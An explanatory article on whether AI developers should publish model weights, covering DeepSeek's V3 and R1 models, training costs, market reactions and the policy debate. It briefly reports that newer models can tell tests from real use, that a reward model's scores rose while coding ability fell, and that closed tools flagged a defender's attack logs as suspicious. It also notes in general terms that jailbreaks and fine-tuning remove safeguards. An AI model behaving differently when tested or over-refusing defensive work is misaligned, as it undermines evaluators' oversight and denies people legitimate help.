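# Open and closed AI model weights: the debate after DeepSeek

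## What open and closed release mean, and how the argument stood before 2025

A company can share a trained AI model in two broad ways. In a closed release, it keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send requests to it. In an open release, it publishes the model as a file that anyone may download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers. Meta published the models in its Llama family, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published many of theirs. Researchers, companies and governments have argued for years over whether developers should publish the most capable models. DeepSeek's release of a strong reasoning model in January 2025 intensified the argument, but most of the terms and positions predate it.

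A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in a file. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program repeatedly guesses the next word of a passage, compares the guess with the real word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. GPT-2, which OpenAI described in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), has 1.5 billion weights, trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Using the trained model requires only the weights and a fairly short program, not the web pages.

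Weights are therefore expensive to produce and very cheap to copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips at the rental rate of the time, $1.80 an hour. Anyone who downloads the weights pays only for the disk space.

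### What a person can do with the weights

People use a closed model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, filter it, refuse it or close the user's account. The developer has no such control over someone who has the weights and runs the model on their own hardware.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a hospital or a bank can run one on its own computers and feed it confidential records without sending them to a third party. This privacy is limited in practice because large models need expensive hardware, which many users rent from a cloud company. Use on a private machine is not monitored by default, but Kapoor and colleagues note that a host specialising in serving particular models knows which ones it is running, so some monitoring is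 possible there.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. People have fine-tuned models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but customers can use only the methods the developer supports.

Fine-tuning is also the easiest way to remove safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so they are not released with the weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, so this safeguard is released with them, but further training can undo it. Customers of closed models also get around safeguards, either by "jailbreaking" (wording a request so that the model answers when it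 should refuse) or by fine-tuning through an API. The developer of a closed model can notice this and correct the model for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users may keep the old one.

Finally, people who have a model's weights can keep using it after the developer changes its mind. Closed developers regularly retire old models, which can leave scientists unable to repeat experiments they ran on them. Downloaded weights remain available, which helps fraudsters as much as scientists. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete a file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could withdraw it.

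### From API access to open source

Few releases are fully open or fully closed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, sets out a seven-step scale of access. The table below keeps the steps that matter most for this debate and adds one between open weights and full open source.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
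|---|---|---|
| API access | Send requests and get answers | Anthropic's Claude models |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers and terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| Open weights with part of the data and training code | Also study part of how the developer made it | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
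| Full open source | Also rebuild the model from the beginning, given enough computing power | Ai2's Olmo 3 |

In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, published *Olmo 3* along with what it calls the entire model flow, so that researchers can trace the model back to its training data. Ai2 announced another week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026. In another of these rare projects, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

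That rarity is why "open source" is usually the wrong name for a downloadable model. Source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program and see how it works. Weights are closer to the finished program. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but none for training them. Licences are another reason the name is often wrong. Llama's restricts how the models can be used, and the licence for Mistral's Medium 3.5 has an exception based on the customer's revenue.

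The Open Source Initiative, which has long judged which software licences count as open source, published a definition of open source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains the definition's compromise on data, which lets developers give "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data instead of publishing it. Some critics think this too lax, arguing that data does for a model what source code does for a program. Others reply that privacy, copyright and consent often make full publication impossible. Even the softer rule excludes nearly everything that people call open source. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable releases for a September 2026 report and found none with the complete data recipe that the definition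 requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

The label "open" matters because laws and public funding can depend on it. Researchers call it "open-washing" when companies claim credit for openness but withhold what outsiders would need to check or rebuild their work. "Open-weight" is more accurate because it means only that the weights are available.

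### Distillation, lag and marginal risk

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, The Decoder reported in *Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* that Nvidia used models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and OpenAI to write image captions, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning for training Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The practice is common, though most developers are less open about it than Nvidia.

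Lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model passes a hard programming test in January and the first open-weight model passes it in October, the lag on that test is nine months.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An open-weight model that repeats Wikipedia's facts about a virus has a low marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming. The idea appears in nearly every later argument about open weights.

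Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and writes down the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers tried the procedure on two cases and got opposite results.

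The group judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software security flaws to be low. Attackers had used tools for this for years, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the group knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable. Photoshop had long made these possible, but open image models could be tuned to a particular person's likeness and then passed on to people with no skill. Many such models ran on a phone or laptop, there were already victims, and good defences were hard to find.

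Both verdicts describe early 2024. The verdict on security flaws also assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks weaker now that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyber operations, as Bengio and colleagues report. The 25 signatories also included people from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, companies with a stake in openness. Their most useful finding may be that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out parts of the analysis. Those studies might have been right about the danger, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased it.

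One objection to the approach is that it compares each release with what is already available, and every release shifts that baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open-weight model raises the chance of some harm by 2 percent of its current level. No single release looks serious, but after twenty the chance is about 49 percent higher (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). Bengio and colleagues warn in general terms about this cumulative effect. Kapoor and colleagues say that their procedure does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot catch dangers nobody has thought of.

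Another problem is that developers measure marginal risk at release, but users go on fine-tuning the model afterwards. Newer models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises both points, and adds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, so the complaint of early 2024 remained unresolved in November 2026.

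### From GPT-2 to Llama

The modern dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published a much smaller version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5 billion weights in November. OpenAI staged the release to give people time to study each version before the next one appeared. It admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model could only delay access to the technology.

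People in a Cornell survey gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size added little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full model, and by then other groups had released larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the staged release, also lists beneficial uses as one reason for publishing the full model. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

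Staged release works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Stability AI planned something similar in 2022 for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, offering access on its own servers first. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Once they were public, users easily got around the filters against sexual images.

Meta had the same experience on a larger scale. In February 2023 it offered its first Llama model to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, and within days a 4chan user had posted a link to the full model. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described Meta filing takedown requests while people on the forum claimed to be running the model at home. In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive,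 Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what the company had done to assess the risk. They acknowledged that open models help science and competition, but argued that companies could update and control closed models more effectively, at least for the time being. As an example, they said Llama had written a note to a parent from someone posing as a son in need of money, a request ChatGPT had refused.

Meta chose to release its model weights openly. It published Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial as well as research use. In July 2024 it released its largest model yet, Llama 3.1, along with an open letter from Zuckerberg titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Zuckerberg compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals on servers, and promised customers control over their own models and data. He also acknowledged Meta's own interest, writing that the company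 does not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's.

A week later the US government gave its view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had requested in an executive order of October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, wrote it after reading 332 public comments. NTIA applied a strict form of marginal risk, counting only risks greater than those from closed models, other technology, and weights already in circulation. It added that releasing an unsafe model would not be wise just because equally unsafe models already existed.

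On that test, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, track the lag between closed and open models, and be ready to act. It acknowledged that under this approach, evidence of a danger might arrive only after someone had released the model that posed it, when restriction would come too late.

### What people assumed in late 2024

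By then, both sides largely shared two beliefs. One was that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, was very expensive to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and people expected the next models to cost several times that. The $6 million figure for Llama 2 did not contradict this, since it covered only rented computing time and Llama 2 was well behind the frontier. On this view, open models near the frontier existed because a very rich company such as Meta chose to give them away. This gave some comfort to people worried about misuse, since a government could hope to regulate the few companies involved.

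The other belief was that open models lagged behind closed ones, though people disagreed about how far. NTIA loosely estimated that the abilities of leading closed models would appear in open ones "within months or years". Zuckerberg thought the gap was closing and predicted that Llama would lead the field from 2025. People who were cautious about open release saw the gap as a useful delay, because the makers of closed models would encounter each new danger first and others could prepare.

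Few Americans expected a Chinese company to upset either belief. The US government had restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022, and many Chinese laboratories had started by building on Llama. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that specialists were following DeepSeek's work well before 2025, but that people in the wider American discussion did not expect its success.

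## What DeepSeek released and what it showed

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the fund financed DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no business model in it.

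DeepSeek released two important models within a month. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced the best-known model of this type, o1, in September 2024. Anyone can download the weights of V3 and R1, and R1's licence (the MIT License) allows almost any use. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples gathered while building R1. It published detailed technical reports but not the full training data, so the models are open-weight rather than open source.

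### How V3 uses part of its weights for each token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses all its weights to process each token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, uses all 405 billion. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts.

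V3 has 61 layers, and a token passes through all of them. In each layer, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a block of weights processes the token by itself. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced that block with 257 smaller blocks, the "experts". One of them processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how a layer chooses among the other 256:

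1. At this point the token is a list of 7,168 numbers. A small component, the router, compares the list with a learned list for each expert and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process the token, along with the expert that processes everything. The other 248 do no work on it.
4. The layer adds up the results. Each of the eight counts in proportion to its score, so an expert with a score of 0.8 out of a combined 4.0 contributes a fifth of the routed total.

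The next layer then scores its own 256 experts and chooses again. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Any specialisation emerges during training, and two neighbouring words in a sentence can go to different experts. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) uses the common simplification of one expert for maths and another for code.

Training such a model can go wrong if a few experts receive most of the tokens, because the others then learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek gave each expert a small adjustable bonus, which the router adds to the expert's score when picking the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused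 ones by the same amount. The bonus doesn't affect how much a chosen expert's output counts. DeepSeek also kept a penalty for uneven use, but gave it an extremely small weight.

The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because any token might need any expert, so the chips must hold all 671 billion weights. In DeepSeek's own service, the smallest unit for reading users' prompts has 32 chips, and the smallest unit for writing answers has 320. Others can run V3 more slowly on much less hardware, but it is far too big for an ordinary computer.

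DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with the American rules of October 2022. It calculates as fast as the H100, the chip sold elsewhere, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because its experts sit on different chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that on the slower of the cluster's two networks, just delivering tokens to their experts would have taken more than 11 days, and all the expert-related traffic could easily have taken longer than the 55-day training run.

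DeepSeek's engineers got around much of this. They limited each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip servers and scheduled data transfers while the chips were calculating. They also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed. In trial runs, this changed the model's error by less than 0.25 percent. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that the chips reached only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed.

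Before any fine-tuning, V3 scored 61.6 percent on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 49.0 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Patel and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was already seven months old when V3 matched it.

### How R1 learned to reason

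Developers had usually taught models to solve problems by showing them solutions that people had written. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. The first result was an experimental model, R1-Zero, built from a version of V3 that had learned to predict text but had not been fine-tuned.

The method depends on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek collected 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine automatically whether one is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the training loop:

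1. Each training step uses 32 problems. The model writes 16 attempts at each, with its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout.
3. The program compares the 16 attempts at the same problem. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
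4. The training software adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct, each correct answer earns 1 point, and the layout reward is the same for all. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason the quality of V3 mattered so much, because a weak starting model would rarely have produced a correct answer to reinforce.

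DeepSeek had introduced this within-group comparison, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in earlier work. The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going. GRPO needs no second model, so it uses less memory and computing. In DeepSeek's own small-scale comparison, a carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO's results, so GRPO's advantage was mainly that it used fewer resources and was more convenient.

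Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the answers and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. They had rewarded the model only for correct answers in the right layout, not for checking its work.

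The model's use of the word "wait" surged after step 8,000, which the researchers describe as an "aha moment". But at about step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and they credit that change with a jump in both length and scores. The longer limit may explain some of the surge. The model's reasoning also built on V3's training text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code with worked solutions. The researchers write that this let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

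R1-Zero was awkward to use, since it mixed English and Chinese and was poor at following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages:

- It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable solutions, which people and V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's output.
- It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
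- It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them worked reasoning.
- It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and safe answers.

Helpfulness cannot be checked against an answer key, so in the last stage another model scored the responses, which was less reliable. When DeepSeek trained on these scores for too long, they kept rising while the trained model's programming got worse. The company therefore used them only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

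The finished model did about as well as o1 on mathematics, contest programming and fixing software bugs, but it trailed o1 on graduate-level science, code editing and short factual questions. These are the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces rating (contest programming) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
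| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's API is hard to reach from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. It suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish the tests that suit their own models. Users rated the two models about equally on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for the style of the answers.

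R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it sometimes reasoned too long about easy questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*.

### What DeepSeek took from public research and what it added

The main ideas behind both models were public before DeepSeek used them. DeepSeek contributed a series of improvements to those ideas, most of which it had published during 2024, and the engineering to make them work together at large scale.

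| Ingredient | Published earlier by others | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google's GShard (2020), Mistral's Mixtral (January 2024) | Smaller experts, one that processes every token, and the adjustable bonus for balancing |
| Attention | Google's Transformer design (2017) | A compressed record of earlier tokens, first used in its V2 model (May 2024) |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Several research groups' methods | A more precise version that worked on a very large model |
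| Predicting several tokens ahead | Research from 2024 | A version that makes the predictions in sequence |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO (2017) | GRPO, and evidence that it can work without human-written solutions |
| Handling longer inputs | A method called YaRN (2023) | Little, as it used the method largely as published |

DeepSeek's compressed record of earlier tokens matters most after training. A model has to store information about the whole conversation so far, which takes up a lot of a chip's memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's method reduces this memory use by about 93 percent per query, which makes the model much cheaper to run.

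The *Brief analysis* concludes that V3's architecture was unsurprising, given how many mixture-of-experts papers had appeared during 2024. Epoch AI takes a similar view of R1, arguing that most of the difficulty lay in building a good, cheap base model, which DeepSeek had spent the year doing. DeepSeek presents its 8-bit training as the first on such a large model, but according to Patel and colleagues, leading American companies had been training this way for some time.

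DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's release of o1. OpenAI kept its method private, but the release showed competitors that training a model to reason at length worked and was worth the money. Patel and colleagues add that this kind of training was so new that a little extra computing brought large gains. They expected catching up to get harder as companies spent more on it.

### The cost of the final runs

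DeepSeek's cost figures drew the most attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* measures training in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip working for an hour. The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, or 2.664 million in all. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

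DeepSeek published the cost of R1's extra training only in September 2025, in a supplement to the Nature paper. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. With 5,000 GPU-hours for producing training examples, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. Several headlines gave this as the cost of R1, including The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, although that article explains that the figure excludes the cost of training V3. The two costs add up to about $5.9 million.

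Epoch AI's check suggests that DeepSeek did not understate its costs, though some people suspected it had. Epoch AI estimated the calculations needed to train a model of V3's design on 14.8 trillion tokens and compared them with what 2,048 chips could do in 55 days. The chips had about four times the necessary capacity, so if anything the reported cost was high. Epoch AI also estimated that R1's extra training had cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. It had to guess the number of attempts per training step, which it had named as its largest source of error.

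The larger problem is that the $5.576 million leaves out many costs. DeepSeek's report states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and it prices the chips at an assumed rent although DeepSeek and High-Flyer mostly run their own data centres. The $294,000 likewise excludes trial runs with a smaller model on A100 chips. Failed and exploratory runs usually take substantial computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that at each of three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs used less than half of the computing spent on research and development.

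Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's wider spending. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek has not published figures to compare with these estimates.

Some news reports then made the opposite mistake. TechSpot, for example, presented the $1.6 billion as DeepSeek's true cost, in contrast to the $5.576 million. But High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips included in that sum and also use them for trading, running models and other research, so most of it does not belong to any one model. A fair figure for developing V3 and R1 would lie between the two, though nobody outside the company can say where. The Decoder found estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions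 of dollars to several hundred million.

### How markets and OpenAI reacted

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and over the following days its app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. A week after the release, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. TechSpot put the loss in market value at about $600 billion, a record for a single day. Investors had expected AI companies to keep buying ever more chips, but a strong model that had apparently cost under $6 million to train made that look doubtful.

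Four days later OpenAI's Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit. A user asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing some of its weights and research. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI published new open weights that August.

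In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how far share prices and indices moved around the two releases. He used closing prices on 24 and 27 January 2025 for R1, and on 15 and 17 July 2026 for K3. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 1.5 percent in both periods, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0 percent in the first and 3.1 percent in the second.

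However, different companies lost the most. After R1, the losses were concentrated among chipmakers, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent. After K3, Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent, while two Chinese competitors of Moonshot AI fell much further: Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) by 35.1 percent and MiniMax by 17.1 percent. Taboga's explanation is that R1 gave investors news about cost, because DeepSeek reported cheap training and charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for its reasoning model. K3's discount was much smaller, at about half the price of a leading OpenAI model, so investors saw it as one more competitor, which was mainly bad news for companies selling similar models with little else to offer.

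This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Taboga warns that the figures are descriptive and do not show what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and to a wider fall in semiconductor shares. The study also relies on market commentary to date each reaction. It has no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu AI or MiniMax, which had not yet gone public, so it cannot show whether their shares would also have fallen after R1.

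Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. If investors in January 2025 were betting that demand for chips would fall, they were wrong. Taboga sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises as people use it more efficiently. Cheaper AI encouraged people to use more of it, and reasoning models also produce far more text per question than earlier ones.

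### What the episode supports

R1 and V3 are strong evidence that a well-funded follower can come close to the frontier with mostly published methods and fairly few chips. DeepSeek did V3's main training run on 2,048 chips in under two months, and R1's reinforcement learning on 512 chips in under two weeks. The recipe also seems to work for others. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce it had shown that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. That makes it less likely that R1 depended on copying OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected and DeepSeek denies. Open models near the frontier no longer depended on one rich American company's willingness to release them.

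V3's low training cost did not show that frontier AI had become cheap. V3 was usually compared with GPT-4. Stanford University's AI Index estimated GPT-4's computing cost at about $79 million, or 14 times V3's. But GPT-4 was 21 months older, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability drops about fourfold each year. At that rate, training a model as good as GPT-4 would have cost about $7 million by December 2024 (79 / 4^1.75 ≈ 7). V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, but by much less than the 14-fold difference suggests. Companies at the frontier also tend to spend such savings on building more capable models, so their costs keep rising.

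Others concluded that American export controls had failed. R1 is weak evidence for that, because the controls had barely begun to affect the chips DeepSeek used. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before any restrictions, and Nvidia said it had delivered the H800s before the United States banned them in 2023. The controls may still have had some effect, since DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to overcome the H800's slow links. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had also obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect, as CTV News reported. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. If the officials are right, chips were getting past the controls, which is a reason to enforce them better and not proof that chips had stopped mattering. A better test of the controls would be whether DeepSeek could keep up once its older chips were out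 of date.

R1 also did not show that closed models had lost their advantage. It matched o1 on some tests four months after OpenAI first announced o1, but by then OpenAI had already published much higher scores for its successor, o3. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in how efficiently its models turned computing into ability. The huge difference in price did not reflect a similar difference in technology. Epoch AI attributed most of it to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's very small ones, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win users. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper still but attracted far less attention.

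## The case for publishing weights

In July 2026 officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which by then competed with the best American ones. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published a letter against restricting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two days earlier, more than 200 startups had sent their own letter to the government. They argued that cutting off models from abroad would weaken American startups and leave the market to the largest AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

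OpenAI and Google were not among the 25 but joined within a day, as the list grew to 50 names (Gupta, *Nvidia Rallied the Industry Behind Open Weights. Then OpenAI Joined Anyway*). By 3 August, Microsoft's online copy of the letter listed more than 270 signers, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open weights but worried about misuse and authoritarian governments (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

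The signers ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern. None of them promises to publish anything, so the letter was easy to sign for OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed.

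### Access, competition and control

The argument from access is that few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, and most jobs do not need the best one. If so, a hospital or a small firm should adapt a published model and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. An API can also offer cheap access, so the case for publishing weights is strongest where an API is unavailable or unsuitable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists uses involving confidential records, neglected languages and places without reliable internet.

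Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company with enough chips can offer the model, so hosts have to compete on price and service. The signers expect this competition to spread to chips and applications. For that to happen, open models must be good enough for customers to switch to them, and someone must keep paying to train them. It isn't obvious who would pay, because competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model and leaves little to cover training.

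One argument for publishing weights is that it gives customers more control. A company that builds on an API depends on its supplier's decisions about prices, terms and which models to retire. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own cases holds the improved model as a file and can move it to another cloud. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information or services.

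The letter presents this control as a source of American sovereignty, but the same reasoning applies to a French ministry that does not want to depend on an American company. In either case, the customer needs staff who can run the model.

### Scrutiny and defence

The signers argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that open ones let many people look for flaws. With the weights, researchers can study a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. They can also attack it with the tools a criminal would use and check the developer's claims about its behavior.

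To support this, the letter cites open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison only partly fits, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line. A corrected model also helps only the users who switch to it. Outsiders can therefore find flaws in open-weight models more easily than they can get them fixed.

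The argument about defenders assumes that attackers will have capable AI whatever American law allows. If so, restricting open models mainly weakens the people protecting hospitals, banks and power grids. Closed models are not always an adequate substitute, because their safeguards can mistake investigators for intruders. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that when Hugging Face analysed an attack on its own systems in 2026, closed tools treated the attack logs as suspicious, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

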